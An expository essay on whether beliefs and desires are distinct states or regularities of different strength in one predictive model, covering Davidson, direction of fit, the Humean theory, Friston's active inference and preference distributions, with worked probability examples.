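# Beliefs and desires as regularities of different strength in one predictive model

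## Beliefs, desires and predictive models

Theories of action in philosophy, psychology and economics usually describe an agent as having two kinds of inner state: beliefs about how things are, and desires about how they should be. Since about 2010 some neuroscientists and philosophers have argued that one kind is enough. They propose that an agent has a single predictive model of its body and surroundings, and that what people call beliefs and desires are both predictions in that model, held with different degrees of firmness. The proposal comes from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain works by predicting its sensory input and reducing the errors in its predictions. Understanding the proposal requires the philosophers' account of what beliefs and desires each do, and stating it exactly requires some elementary probability.

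### Explaining an action

A woman opens the fridge, and a friend explains that she wanted milk and believed there was some inside. The explanation depends on both the desire and the belief. If she had wanted milk but believed the carton was empty, she might have gone to the shop. If she had believed there was milk but didn't want any, she would have left the fridge shut.

Philosophers call beliefs and desires *propositional attitudes* because each is a stance towards a proposition. Both can involve the same proposition, as someone can believe that there is milk in her glass or want there to be. Dewhurst (2017) points out in *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain* that everyday talk treats belief as all or nothing. Predictive theories deal in probabilities, so the beliefs they describe come in degrees. A person doesn't have to be able to put these beliefs into words. Yon, Heyes and Press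 (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, count even patterns of activity in sensory systems as belief-like.

Donald Davidson gave this sort of explanation its best-known form in 1963. In his account, the *primary reason* for an action consists of a pro-attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind (Speaks 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). The woman favours actions that get her milk, and she believes that opening this fridge is one of them. Davidson also held that the primary reason causes the action, rather than only making sense of it afterwards. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, count urges, approval, admiration and the judgement that an act is dutiful as pro-attitudes, and mostly use "desire" for all of them.

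Decision theory has the same division in numbers. An agent gives each outcome a probability and a utility (how good it would be), and picks the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of action *a* = sum over outcomes *o* of P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose milk is worth 10 to the woman, opening the fridge takes no effort, and the effort of walking to the shop, which certainly has milk, subtracts 4. If she thinks there is a 90% chance of milk in the fridge, opening it scores 9 and the shop scores 6. If she thinks the chance is 20%, the fridge scores 2 and the shop still scores 6, so she goes out, even though her desire for milk hasn't changed. Her desire can also change while her belief stays the same. If she still thinks the chance is 20% but milk is worth only 3 to her, walking to the shop scores −1, so she doesn't go.

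### Direction of fit

The usual way to tell beliefs and desires apart is by *direction of fit*: a belief that doesn't match the world ought to change, whereas a desire that doesn't match the world calls for a change in the world. The idea appears in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), but Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, gives John Searle most of the credit for its spread. Searle illustrates it with Cinderella, who takes the size of her foot as given when she shops for shoes and looks for a shoe to fit it, while the prince takes the shoe as given and looks for a foot. Likewise, someone with a desire takes the desire as given and looks for a state of the world to match it, while a believer takes the world as given. Searle adds that a person can correct a false belief by admitting the mistake, but can't satisfy a desire that way.

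Kissine doubts that the distinction is more than a metaphor. Suppose one person believes that it will rain tomorrow and another wants it to. If it stays dry, the world fails to match either person's attitude, and the believer, too, was expecting the world to come to match. This difficulty arises for attitudes about the future, so it is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the distinction to predictions.

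Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gives a more literal version in a passage that Bromwich (2009) quotes and then attacks in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*. Smith asks what happens to a belief or desire when the person who has it perceives that its content is false. If the woman sees that her glass is empty, a belief that it is full tends to disappear, while a desire that it be full tends to last and disposes her to fill it. This makes direction of fit a difference in causal behaviour, which an observer could in principle check. Sobel and Copp object that this departs somewhat from the original idea, which concerned how beliefs and desires depend on the facts, because Smith's test relates them to another mental state, the perception.

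Smith's reading fits a theory of desire that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes as the most widely held. On this theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Janet wants a mango if she is disposed to go to the fridge, the shop or a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. She may have this disposition without acting on it, because she is asleep or wants something else more. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, judgements of goodness, attention or reward-based learning. Dennis Stampe offers a counterexample to the disposition theory. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault may start to serve that way because of that belief. The belief disposes the player to double-fault, even though the player has no desire to.

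### The Humean theory of motivation

The view that reason alone never moves anyone to act is named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Junker and colleagues break the modern *Humean theory of motivation* into separate claims. Explaining an action that someone takes as a means to an end requires both a belief and a desire. Desires do not reduce to beliefs. Only desires have motivational force, so a belief can direct the woman to the fridge, but she won't go without some desire. Many Humeans add that beliefs and desires vary independently, so two people could agree about every fact and want opposite things. David Lewis wrote that "Any values can go with any credences", where a credence is a degree of belief.

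Smith defends the theory by arguing that having a motivating reason means having a goal, that having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit, and that being in such a state is desiring. The last step assumes that no belief could also have a desire's direction of fit. Smith calls a state with both directions of fit "plain incoherent", because it would tend both to vanish and to persist when the person saw that its content was false. Bromwich agrees that a state can't have both directions of fit towards the same content, but argues that a belief could have them towards different contents. For example, a woman who believes that adultery is wrong would drop the belief if she met a decisive reason against it. While she holds it, it disposes her to be faithful, which is different from making adultery wrong.

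An opponent of the Humean theory can keep the idea of direction of fit. Junker and colleagues observe that one can accept that people sometimes adjust their minds to the world and sometimes the world to their minds, and still deny that this takes two kinds of state. Anyone who takes this position must explain how the agent settles whether its mind or the world should change, and predictive processing has at least the materials for such an explanation.

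### A model that predicts its input

*A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* starts with an animal that has one light receptor and must work out the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects. The tutorial assumes that the average light intensity is the square of the item's diameter, so items 2 and 3 units across reflect an average of 4 and 9 units of light. The receptor's readings are noisy and scatter around the average in a bell curve.

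The animal also knows from experience how large food items usually are. This knowledge is its *prior*, the probability it gives to each size before the current reading. The prior and the rule that leads from size to light together make up a *generative model*, a probability model of how hidden states of the world (here, size) produce what the animal senses (here, light). The animal can use this model to predict a reading. The difference between the predicted and actual readings is the *prediction error*.

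How far an error should change the animal's estimate depends on *precision*, the inverse of variance. A bell curve with variance 4 has precision 0.25; a narrower one with variance 1 has precision 1. *A Computational Theory of Mindfulness Based Cognitive Therapy* glosses precision as the confidence one places in a prior, or as the signal-to-noise ratio of a sensory input, and describes the revised estimate as always a compromise between the two. The arithmetic is easiest for a receptor whose average reading simply equals the size. Suppose that the animal expects an item of 10 mm and the receptor reads 16 mm, an error of 6. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on evidence, then gives

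new estimate = 10 + 6 × (sensory precision) / (sensory precision + prior precision)

If both precisions are 0.25, the estimate moves halfway, to 13 mm. If the prior's precision is nine times greater, at 2.25, the same reading moves the estimate only to 10.6 mm, so the animal learns much less from it.

Predictive processing extends this to the whole brain. Yon and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which higher areas carry hypotheses about the activity of lower ones, and the lower areas send back the mismatch. The weights can shift with circumstances. It helps to give the senses more precision in an unfamiliar place, and to rely more on prior expectations in fog or noise. The brain can remove an error by revising the prediction, as the animal did with its food, or by moving muscles and organs until the input matches the prediction. *Active inference* is the branch of predictive processing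 that explains action in the second way.

### Steepness

Precision belongs to bell curves, and an agent also has expectations about matters with no scale, such as whether there is milk in the fridge. A more general notion is *steepness*: how fast log-probability falls away from a favoured value. (The logarithms here are natural ones.)

For a bell curve with mean *m* and precision *p*, the log-probability of a value *x* is

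log P(*x*) = constant − ½ *p* (*x* − *m*)²

The downhill slope at *x* is therefore *p*(*x* − *m*), which is zero at the peak and grows in proportion to the distance from it, at a rate set by the precision *p*. For the animal's weaker prior, with precision 0.25, an item of 16 mm lies 4.5 below the peak in log-probability, on a slope of 1.5 per millimetre, and is about 90 times less probable than an item of 10 mm. The firmer prior is nine times as precise, so the drop in log-probability and the slope are also nine times larger, at 40.5 and 13.5 per millimetre. This makes the 16 mm item about 400,000 trillion times less probable than the 10 mm item.

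For separate outcomes, steepness is the log-odds between them, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the woman thinks it 90% likely that there is milk, the log-odds are log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. At 99.9% they are about 6.9, and at 50% they are zero and the ground is flat. Because there is no distance between "milk" and "no milk", steepness here is only the size of a drop, whereas on the bell curve it is also a gradient. A drop on the bell curve is also a log-odds. For the animal's weaker prior, the drop of 4.5 is the log-odds between 10 mm and 16 mm.

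Log-odds also show how much evidence it takes to overturn an expectation, because under Bayes's rule each independent piece of evidence adds to them or subtracts from them. Suppose the woman finds an empty carton in the bin, which is ten times as likely if the milk has run out as if it hasn't. This lowers the log-odds of her expectation by 2.3, which is enough to bring it from 90% to about even. An expectation of 99.9% would need three independent findings of that strength to fall as far as even.

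### The landscape and the proposal

A single landscape of probability can represent all of an agent's predictions. Each point is a possible situation, including how warm the room is, where the milk is and how hungry the agent is. Height is log-probability, and every regularity the agent has absorbed is a peak. The expectation that the neighbour's car is usually outside by six is a low, broad hill, which a week of late arrivals would be enough to shift. The expectation that the agent does not go for days without food might be a peak with very steep sides. The picture flattens a space of very many dimensions, and many regularities hold only under certain conditions (the bins go out if it is Tuesday), so their peaks appear in only part of the landscape.

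Neuroscientists often draw the landscape upside down, with likely states in valleys. *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain*, by Carhart-Harris and Friston, proposes that psychedelic drugs relax the precision of the brain's priors, and describes a loss of precision as a flattening of the landscape. The paper's landscape shows free energy, roughly a measure of how badly the brain's current estimates account for its input, so its steep-sided valleys correspond to the steep peaks described here.

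Some of the peaks depend on what the agent does. *Having eaten by tonight* is very probable for most people, but only because they will take steps to eat. *An informal definition of goals for embedded agents*, a short post about agents that are part of the world they model, defines goals as events that are likely, but only if the agent acts to make them happen.

Under this proposal, an agent has one generative model, and its beliefs and desires are regularities in that model that differ only in strength. People call a regularity a belief when it is weak enough for evidence to change it, and a desire when it is so strong that the agent changes the world to match it.

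This is the *one-model view*. As Yon and colleagues explain it, a hungry rat predicts that its hunger will pass, and therefore predicts that it will press the lever, and this second prediction makes it press. Junker and colleagues call this strand "optimistic" predictive processing and distinguish it from a later "preference" strand, in which the agent has a second probability distribution for the outcomes it prefers. Yon and colleagues themselves favour separating wanting, which tracks what is valuable to the agent, from predicting, which tracks what is probable. In *Agents as webs of beliefs*, an informal essay on the theory of agents, goals are themselves beliefs, but forces called drives pull the agent's credences in them upwards, while evidence holds its empirical beliefs in place.

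## The view that desires are steep predictions

The one-model view takes its mathematics from Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, and much of its philosophy from Andy Clark of the University of Sussex. In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark write that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". A forecast of rain doesn't make it rain, so the view needs a mechanism by which some predictions bring about what they predict, and its defenders locate one in the spinal cord.

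### How a prediction moves a limb

When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the thigh muscle stretches briefly. Receptors in the muscle called muscle spindles fire faster, sending signals to motor neurons in the spinal cord. Those neurons make the muscle contract, which undoes the stretch and causes the leg to kick.

Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, propose that voluntary movement uses the same loop as the knee jerk. Suppose a woman bends her elbow to lift a glass. Her motor cortex sends down a prediction of the *proprioceptive* signals (signals about the body's position) that she would receive if the elbow were already bending. Because her arm is still straight, her biceps is longer than predicted and its spindles fire faster than predicted. Circuits in the spinal cord compare the predicted and actual signals, and the difference, a prediction error,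 drives the motor neurons of the biceps. As the muscle shortens, the spindles fire more slowly and the error shrinks, until the elbow has bent and no error is left to drive the muscle. In the knee jerk, the doctor creates the error by stretching the muscle, whereas here the brain creates it by changing the prediction. The prediction covers the whole course of the movement, including its speed and acceleration, so the arm follows the predicted path to its end point.

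In the usual theory of motor control, the brain sends commands rather than predictions. A command specifies what a muscle should do, so the right command for bringing a hand to the mouth depends on where the hand starts. A prediction specifies only the sensations that should result, and the spinal cord determines which contractions will produce them. Adams and colleagues cite experiments on monkeys in which stimulating a single point in the motor cortex could activate either the biceps or the triceps, depending on how far the arm was already bent. Half a second of stimulation moved the arm to the same place from any starting position. They acknowledge that such long stimulation is artificial and that its interpretation is disputed.

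Adams and colleagues' main evidence is anatomical. In the visual system, the connections that run down the hierarchy spread widely and modulate their targets, while those that run up are more focused and drive their targets. If the motor cortex sends predictions, its downward connections should resemble those in vision, and they mostly do, though they begin in different layers of cortex. This is evidence against the view that the motor cortex sends simple commands, but it is weaker evidence that the signals are predictions. In threshold control theory, an older rival, the brain also specifies the sensory conditions under which muscles start to work, but those conditions aren't treated as predictions.

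The loop also bears on when an agent should change its mind and when it should change the world. No reflex directly cancels a visual error, so the error travels up the hierarchy and corrects the prediction. A proprioceptive error first triggers a reflex, which can cancel it through movement. *Active inference and speech motor control*, a 2026 application of the theory, makes a similar distinction in speech. Movement fulfills the prediction about the mouth and tongue, while the prediction about the sound changes to match what the speaker hears. Van de Cruys and colleagues think this largely settles when to act, because precise proprioceptive predictions are wired to produce movement and the agent's model also contains expectations about which errors to act on.

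No reflex directly fulfils a desire for milk. The desire can affect the biceps only through a hierarchy, in which the prediction of drinking milk leads to predictions of a carton in the hand, then of an arm reaching forward, and finally of particular signals from particular muscles. *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* describes this process and adds that the brain reduces the sensation that the limb is at rest as a movement begins.

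### Steepness and the pull on the world

Body temperature illustrates the role of precision. Suppose an agent predicts a temperature of 37 °C and its sensors read 35, with a sensory precision of 1. If the prior precision is 9, Bayes's rule moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the reading, to 36.8. The estimate still differs from the reading by 1.8, and since the agent has finished revising, only a change in the reading can remove this error. The pull on the world, meaning how strongly the error drives shivering or a search for a coat, is the sensory precision times the remaining error, which here is 1.8. If the prior precision is 1/9 instead, the estimate settles at 35.2 and the pull is only 0.2.

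| Prior precision | Settled estimate (°C) | Remaining error | Pull on the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 36.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1/9 | 35.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When a prediction doesn't match what an agent observes, the agent mostly acts to make the prediction true if it is steep, and mostly revises it if it is shallow. Both kinds lead to some action and some revision, and no row of the table marks a boundary between belief and desire.

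The pull can also be read as a slope in the landscape. The estimate settles where the prior pulls it up as strongly as the sensors pull it down. The prior's pull is its slope at that point, which is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 for the steep prediction and 1/9 × 1.8 = 0.2 for the shallow one. So the force with which the agent acts equals the prior's slope at the estimate.

Suppose that a cold room cools the body by 0.045 °C a minute and each unit of pull warms it by 0.1 °C a minute. The steep prediction pulls with 0.9 times the gap between 37 °C and the reading, and the shallow one with 0.1 times the gap. The temperature of the agent with the steep prediction levels off at 36.5 °C, while that of the agent with the shallow one would keep falling to 32.5 °C, and its estimate would fall too.

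All of this assumes that the prior stays fixed. If the agent instead treated its temperature as constant and each reading as independent evidence about it, the steep prediction would also reach 35.2. It would take 81 readings of 35 to get there, while the shallow prediction needs only one. High precision only slows this change, so for the prediction to keep working as a desire, something must also stop evidence from accumulating against it.

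### Simulated agents with no reward

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, built agents that worked this way. They were challenging reinforcement learning, the theory that an agent learns to choose actions by the reward that follows them. Their agents received no reward and had no utilities. Each had a generative model that predicted how its sensations should unfold but didn't represent action. The agent took whatever action reduced the difference between those predictions and its sensations.

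Friston and colleagues gave one agent the expectation that it would move along a Lorenz attractor, a path that loops unpredictably around two centres without repeating. They made its expectations about its own motion extremely precise, with a standard deviation of 0.00034. Nothing in its surroundings moved like that, and an agent that did nothing would have drifted to a halt. This agent drove itself around the attractor. When they pushed the agent, it cancelled the push and kept to its path. With action switched off, the same push left it wandering around its resting point.

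Friston and colleagues then used the mountain-car problem, a standard test from control theory. A car in a valley has to park at the top of a hill that is too steep for its engine, so it must first back up the opposite slope, away from its goal, to gain momentum. They began by adding forces to the landscape that carried the car to the summit from wherever it was. The agent, unable to act, went through 16 trials this way and learned to expect that cars end up at the top. Then they removed the extra forces and let it act. The car reversed up the far slope, ran down through the valley, climbed to the summit and held itself there with a small steady push. A strong gusting wind hardly disturbed it, because the agent didn't expect wind and cancelled its effects.

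Whether the car acted depended on the precision of its learned expectations. When Friston and colleagues lowered this precision, the car at first rocked back and forth until it had more speed than it needed. With still lower precision, it moved in a repeating pattern at the bottom, and eventually it stopped acting and moved only under gravity. They compare this decline with the reduced movement in Parkinson's disease, in which the brain loses dopamine. They suggest that dopamine sets the precision of predictions, whereas on the more usual account it signals errors in predicting reward.

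The simulation shows that an agent guided only by predictions can pursue a goal by a roundabout route, but it is less clear that this does away with desires. The experimenters chose a desired state and gave it to the agent by building a world in which that state came about by itself. They also switched off learning about the surroundings during the test, so the agent could not discover that cars in ordinary hills roll back to the bottom. This protected its prediction from contrary evidence, as the temperature example required.

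### What a single kind of state would explain

If this view is right, evidence and desires can be measured on one scale, log-probability, whereas decision theory needs both probabilities and utilities to rank two actions. Under the steep prediction, the log-probability of a temperature of 35 °C is 18 below the peak (half of 9 times 2 squared). An agent that is 99.9% sure of having supper has log-odds of 6.9 for it. If it can either get warm or eat, and the two expectations are independent, being warm and hungry is more probable than being cold and fed, so the agent expects that outcome and acts on it. It needs no separate utilities to weigh warmth against food. The empty milk carton that changed the log-odds by 2.3 would have changed them by the same amount whether the expectation was a belief or a desire.

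The theory would also need no separate reward signal. In reinforcement learning, an agent has to estimate the value of every state, meaning the reward it can expect from there onwards, which takes a lot of computation. Friston and colleagues replace value with the absence of surprise, so a rewarding state is one that the agent visits often and has come to expect. A punishment such as a shock is surprising, which makes the predictions that led up to it less precise, and the agent stops acting on them. A teacher changes what an agent pursues by changing the environment in which it forms its expectations.

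Perhaps the greatest attraction of the one-model view is that it offers an explanation of why desires lead to action at all. The disposition theory describes well what desires do, but doesn't explain what about a desire moves anyone to act. On the one-model view, a precise prediction produces an error in the spinal cord, which makes a muscle contract. The view posits no motivational force beyond this chain of causes.

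On this view, direction of fit is a matter of degree and can change. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe a child who thinks of herself as brilliant at maths. While she is confident in that expectation, it works as a goal, and she studies to live up to it. If her results keep disappointing her, she lowers the expectation, and the goal becomes a belief about her abilities. They treat a hunger striker as someone whose political expectations temporarily have more precision than the expectation of food, which for most people is about as firm as any. They also point to the placebo effect. People who confidently expect relief from pain often feel less of it, with effects that reach the spinal cord, and the amount of relief varies when experimenters alter people's confidence. This is good evidence that the precision of an expectation can change the body, but it doesn't show that the expectation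 is the desire, because people in pain want relief however confident they are of getting it.

Van de Cruys and colleagues answer the charge of vagueness by arguing that it applies to the traditional theory, whose pairs of beliefs and desires can be adjusted to fit almost any behaviour. A psychologist who says that people give to charity because they want to be charitable, for example, has explained very little. On the predictive theory, by contrast, once a theorist has specified an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations, everything else it does must follow from its reducing prediction error over the long term. But the initial expectations include the kinds of state the organism should be in, and a theorist who may choose these freely has as much room for adjustment as one who chooses desires. The predictive theory is therefore more testable only if biology fixes these expectations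 independently, as it plausibly does for temperature and blood sugar but doesn't obviously do for charity.

### Webs of predictions

Few desires resemble the prediction of a temperature. People can spend months wanting to finish a degree or see a film without doing anything about it. Clark (2020), in *Beyond desire?*, treats desires as webs of prior "beliefs" (Clark's quotation marks) that shape an agent's predictions, some of which are positioned to produce action. These states are beliefs in the statistician's sense, and Clark holds that they play the roles of both belief and desire.

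One of Clark's examples is wanting to go to the cinema. A person may have a standing expectation of being someone who sees films regularly. This makes a film likely on some evening this week, and by Friday afternoon the expectation has narrowed to being in a particular seat at eight o'clock. That implies leaving the house at half past seven, which implies standing up from the sofa. Only this last prediction specifies sensations precise enough to engage a reflex. The slower predictions act by making the faster ones probable. On this view, a desire that isn't producing any action is a prediction that hasn't yet been connected to the present moment.

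Junker and colleagues explain how such a prediction can be false when it first arises and still lead to action. Clark treats the prediction as *counterfactual*, meaning that it is about what the person would observe if they acted. The brain in effect predicts that the person is already in the cinema. This prediction conflicts with the sight of the living room, and going to the cinema removes the conflict. Clark describes desires as "varying forms and time-scales of prediction", whose motivational force depends on their precision relative to other predictions. A person who would like both to see the film and to have an early night has two webs that lead to incompatible predictions about eight o'clock, and acts on the more precise prediction.

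This largely answers the complaint that human motives are too varied for a theory built on thermostats. It also changes what "steep" has to mean. The standing expectation of seeing films needn't be very firm, and a month without one might weaken it only slightly. But the chain of conditional predictions that leads from that expectation to moving the legs has to be precise when the person gets up. In Clark's version, then, the strength of a desire depends on a whole set of predictions and the circumstances that activate them, and need not correspond to a single peak in the landscape.

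### Feeling better as a prediction

For precision to explain desire, it has to change with the situation. A hungry person who smells bread should become more inclined to look for food, and less inclined after eating. Several authors think that feelings make these adjustments. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) start from "first priors", predictions to which the system gives priority over others. They argue that affect (feelings and moods) changes the precision of predictions from one situation to the next. On their account, a person then experiences their surroundings through their desires, as things that invite action.

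Krupnik's *Born to act* (2025) develops the idea into a theory of desire, beginning with organisms that have none. A bacterium swims towards food because its chemical sensors connect directly to its molecular motor, so it can't perceive the food and hold back. Honeybees can hold back, since they watch another bee's dance to the end before flying to the flowers it indicates. According to Krupnik, living things act by default, and the ability to put off an action and perhaps not perform it at all makes desire possible. Habits don't require desire either. A person entering a room can reach for the light switch without wanting anything in particular, because the brain predicts the movement with high precision.

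In this account, desire proper is a hierarchy of inferences. The top level is *raw desire*, a conscious expectation of feeling better. At this level, someone who wants a sweet has an expectation about their own feelings, not about the sweet. The next level down is *affective charge*, a running measure of how well the agent is reducing its prediction errors. When errors fall faster than before, the charge rises and the agent feels good, and when progress slows, the agent feels bad. Affective charge sets the precision of the agent's *policies*, the sequences of actions it could carry out. At the level of policies, the general expectation of feeling better becomes a desire for something in particular. The results of the chosen policy then feed back into the charge.

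In active inference, each policy has a score, its expected free energy, and a lower score makes the policy more probable. The precision of policies multiplies the differences between their scores. Suppose going to the fridge scores one unit lower than staying on the sofa. At a precision of 1, the log-odds in favour of the fridge are 1, or about 2.7 to 1, and the person may well stay on the sofa. At a precision of 5, the log-odds are 5, or about 148 to 1, and they almost certainly get up. They have become more confident in the policy, but they needn't have become hungrier or changed their opinion of what is in the fridge.

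Krupnik considers what happens when the hungry person finds the fridge empty. The shop is some way off, lunch is hours away, and the hunger will get worse until then. The person can cope by expecting to feel worse for a while, so that the discomfort no longer counts as an error. Or they can hold more firmly to the expectation of feeling good and discount the hunger, which leaves them readier to notice a café on the way to work. Both responses change a prediction about feeling so that the person can tolerate a delay in fulfilling the prediction about food.

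Krupnik puts the *default mode network*, a set of brain regions that are active when people rest or think about themselves, at the top of the hierarchy. Its resting activity correlates with impulsiveness, and with a loss of pleasure in some patients. The theory also requires the network to become active before a goal-directed desire and the accompanying release of dopamine, but Krupnik knows of no data showing this.

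Krupnik's account keeps the central claim that a desire is a kind of prediction, but drops the idea that any sufficiently firm prediction is a desire, since habits are firm and Krupnik doesn't count them as desires. A desire also has to be about how the agent will feel, and the steepness of policies now matters more than the steepness of outcomes. This is closer to ordinary experience, in which wanting something feels different from expecting it. The drawback is that the account distinguishes desires from other predictions partly by their subject matter, where the original proposal relied on strength.

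### Does the free energy principle force the view?

Friston has a more ambitious argument, which doesn't depend on reflexes or dopamine. Anything that lasts must keep to a small part of all the states it could be in. A fish that spends much of its time out of water soon dies, so if we observed a fish many times, we would find it in some states often and in others almost never. In the technical sense, the *surprise* of a state is its negative log-probability, so the rare states are surprising, and anything that lasts keeps its average surprise low. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, which Friston wrote with Ping Ao, adds that a fish doesn't have to learn that being out of water is surprising, because that is part of what it is to be a fish.

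An organism can't calculate its surprise directly, because it would have to know every hidden cause of what it senses. It can calculate its *variational free energy*, which is never smaller than its surprise and depends only on its sensations and its internal model. By keeping its free energy low, through perception or action, it therefore keeps its surprise low too. The *free energy principle* is the claim that any system that persists will minimise its free energy, or appear to. Such a system expects the conditions in which it survives. This is also the standard reply to the objection that it should stay in a dark room to avoid surprise.

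If the principle is true of everything that persists and mentions only expectations and sensations, it may seem to leave no room for desires as a separate kind of state. In 2013 Clark described a "desert landscape" in which "there are neither goals nor reward signals as such", but he resisted the idea at the time. Junker and colleagues report that Friston and others have since endorsed it, at least on occasion, as a consequence of the principle. If they are right, the one-model view would be true of every possible agent, and a Humean psychology would be ruled out in advance.

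The reply depends on the words "or appear to". Junker and colleagues distinguish two readings of the principle. The first is that persisting systems contain mechanisms that minimise free energy, and if every such mechanism excluded desires, the desert would follow. The second is that any persisting system can be described *as if* it minimised free energy, whatever goes on inside it. Similarly, a ray of light passing from air into water takes the quickest path between two points, and physicists can predict its course from that fact, but no one concludes that the ray compares routes. The principle is supposed to cover oil drops as well as people, so its truth can hardly depend on their having the same inner workings.

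Friston's recent wording favours the second reading. In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) write that the principle "allows one to describe" a system as inferring the causes of its observations, and call this a "somewhat tautological description of self-organisation". They add that nobody has yet established a comparable description for some important classes of open systems. To apply the principle, they explain, the modeller specifies the states that a system prefers, or that are characteristic of it, as priors in its generative model. That is a decision about how to write the preferences down, and an engineer could make it for a system built in some other way.

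An animal could have beliefs and desires of exactly the kind Hume's followers describe, stored in different parts of the brain and learned by different rules. If its desires were sensible and its beliefs mostly true, it would stay fed, warm and out of danger. An observer who recorded its states over a lifetime would find them concentrated in a small region of the possible states, and could write down a single probability distribution under which the animal seemed to be fulfilling its own expectations. The free energy principle would apply to this animal as well as it applies to Friston's car, so we can't use the principle to determine whether real brains use one kind of state or two, which is a question about their mechanisms.

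## The view that preferences are a second distribution

In the temperature example, the agent with the steep prediction overestimated its temperature, putting it at 36.8 °C while its sensors read 35 °C, and the remaining error drove it to warm up. An agent with two distributions doesn't need to overestimate. It can put its temperature at 35 °C in one distribution, give most of the probability in the other to 37 °C, and choose the action it expects to bring the first closer to the second.

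Active inference has had models of this kind since 2015. Junker and colleagues trace them to a paper in which Friston and his co-authors had an agent compare possible futures before acting. The car in Friston's 2009 simulation couldn't do this, because it only corrected errors as they arose. Junker and colleagues argue that both defenders and critics of active inference have overlooked how much difference the newer models make.

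### A, B and C

The usual version describes the agent's situation as a *partially observable Markov decision process*. In such a process, the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the agent's action, and the agent sees only signs of the state. The agent has three tables of probabilities, conventionally called A, B and C.

A gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. If the woman who wants milk lifts a carton without looking inside, the hidden state is whether the carton is full, and the observation is how heavy it feels. A full carton might feel heavy 95 times in 100 and an empty one 5 times in 100. B gives, for each action, the probability that one state will follow another. If the kitchen has no milk, a trip to the shop almost always changes that, while staying on the sofa leaves the kitchen as it was. Agents can learn both tables by exploring.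 If the shop closes down, B is wrong and ought to change.

C also assigns probabilities to outcomes, but here a high probability means the agent prefers the outcome. C might give 0.9 to tea with milk and 0.1 to tea without. Modellers can define C over observations or over the agent's internal states, as *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* explains. They can also leave preferences out. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* gives the example of a laboratory task in which people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving. It makes sense to treat people in this task as having no preferred direction.

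Junker and colleagues cite a machine-learning textbook that describes the same kind of decision process outside active inference, with "reward nodes" in place of C.

### Risk and ambiguity

The agent uses all three tables to calculate each policy's expected free energy, for which a lower score is better. One common form of the score has two parts:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the distance between the outcomes that the agent expects from a policy and the outcomes that it prefers. If Q(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* under the policy, then

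risk = sum over outcomes *o* of Q(*o*) × log(Q(*o*) / C(*o*))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from C. It is zero when the two distributions match and large when the policy would often lead to outcomes that are improbable under C. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes it as the contrast between how things are and how they should be for the agent.

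Ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain about the agent's observations even if it knew which state it was in. Entropy measures this uncertainty, and is 0 for a certain outcome and about 0.69 for the toss of a fair coin. Suppose the woman can look for the milk with the kitchen light on or in the dark. With the light on, she will see a carton if there is one and an empty shelf if there isn't, so the ambiguity is 0. In the dark, she has an even chance of seeing what looks like a carton, whether or not one is there, so the ambiguity is 0.69. If the two policies carry equal risk and the precision of policies is 1, she is twice as likely to switch on the light as to look in the dark.

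An agent with no preferences would therefore still have a reason to choose some policies over others. Torresan and colleagues add two terms to the formula, which lower a policy's score if the agent would learn something about A or B by carrying it out. For a policy of several steps, the agent adds up the scores of the steps.

### Wanting food more

The effect of C is easiest to see when nothing is ambiguous. Suppose an agent can look for food in two places. It expects to find food in the first with probability 0.8 and in the second with probability 0.3, and it can always tell whether it has found any. C gives 0.9 to food and 0.1 to no food. The risk of going to the first place is

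0.8 × log(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1) = 0.044

and the same sum for the second place gives 1.03. At a policy precision of 1, the agent goes to the first place with probability 0.73. If C gives food 0.99 instead, both risks rise, but the gap between them widens.

| Probability of food in C | Risk of the first place | Risk of the second place | Probability of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
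| 0.9 | 0.044 | 1.03 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.43 | 2.62 | 0.90 |

The second agent wants food more, so it chooses more decisively, but it has the same beliefs about where food is. Beliefs can also change while preferences stay the same. If the first agent learns that the chance of food in the first place has fallen to 0.2, the risk of going there rises to 1.36 and the agent goes there with probability 0.42, while C still assigns food a probability of 0.9. Belief and preference vary separately here, as probability and utility do in decision theory.

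### Optimistic and preference predictive processing

Junker and colleagues call the one-model strand *optimistic predictive processing*. On this view, the agent has to be optimistic about its surroundings as well as itself. Real environments are often cold or short of food, and an agent that learned this too well would stop predicting warmth and meals. The philosopher Wanja Wiese writes that adaptive action therefore involves "systematic misrepresentations of the environment".

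In *preference predictive processing*, an agent can have accurate beliefs about its surroundings without losing its desires. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent in a world where everything is either red or blue. Its preferences, C, favour seeing red. It starts out not knowing which places are which colour, and as it explores it finds only blue. A changes so that the agent expects blue wherever it is, but C stays the same, so the agent still prefers red. Junker and colleagues conclude that it is a Humean creature, with beliefs and desires that it updates separately.

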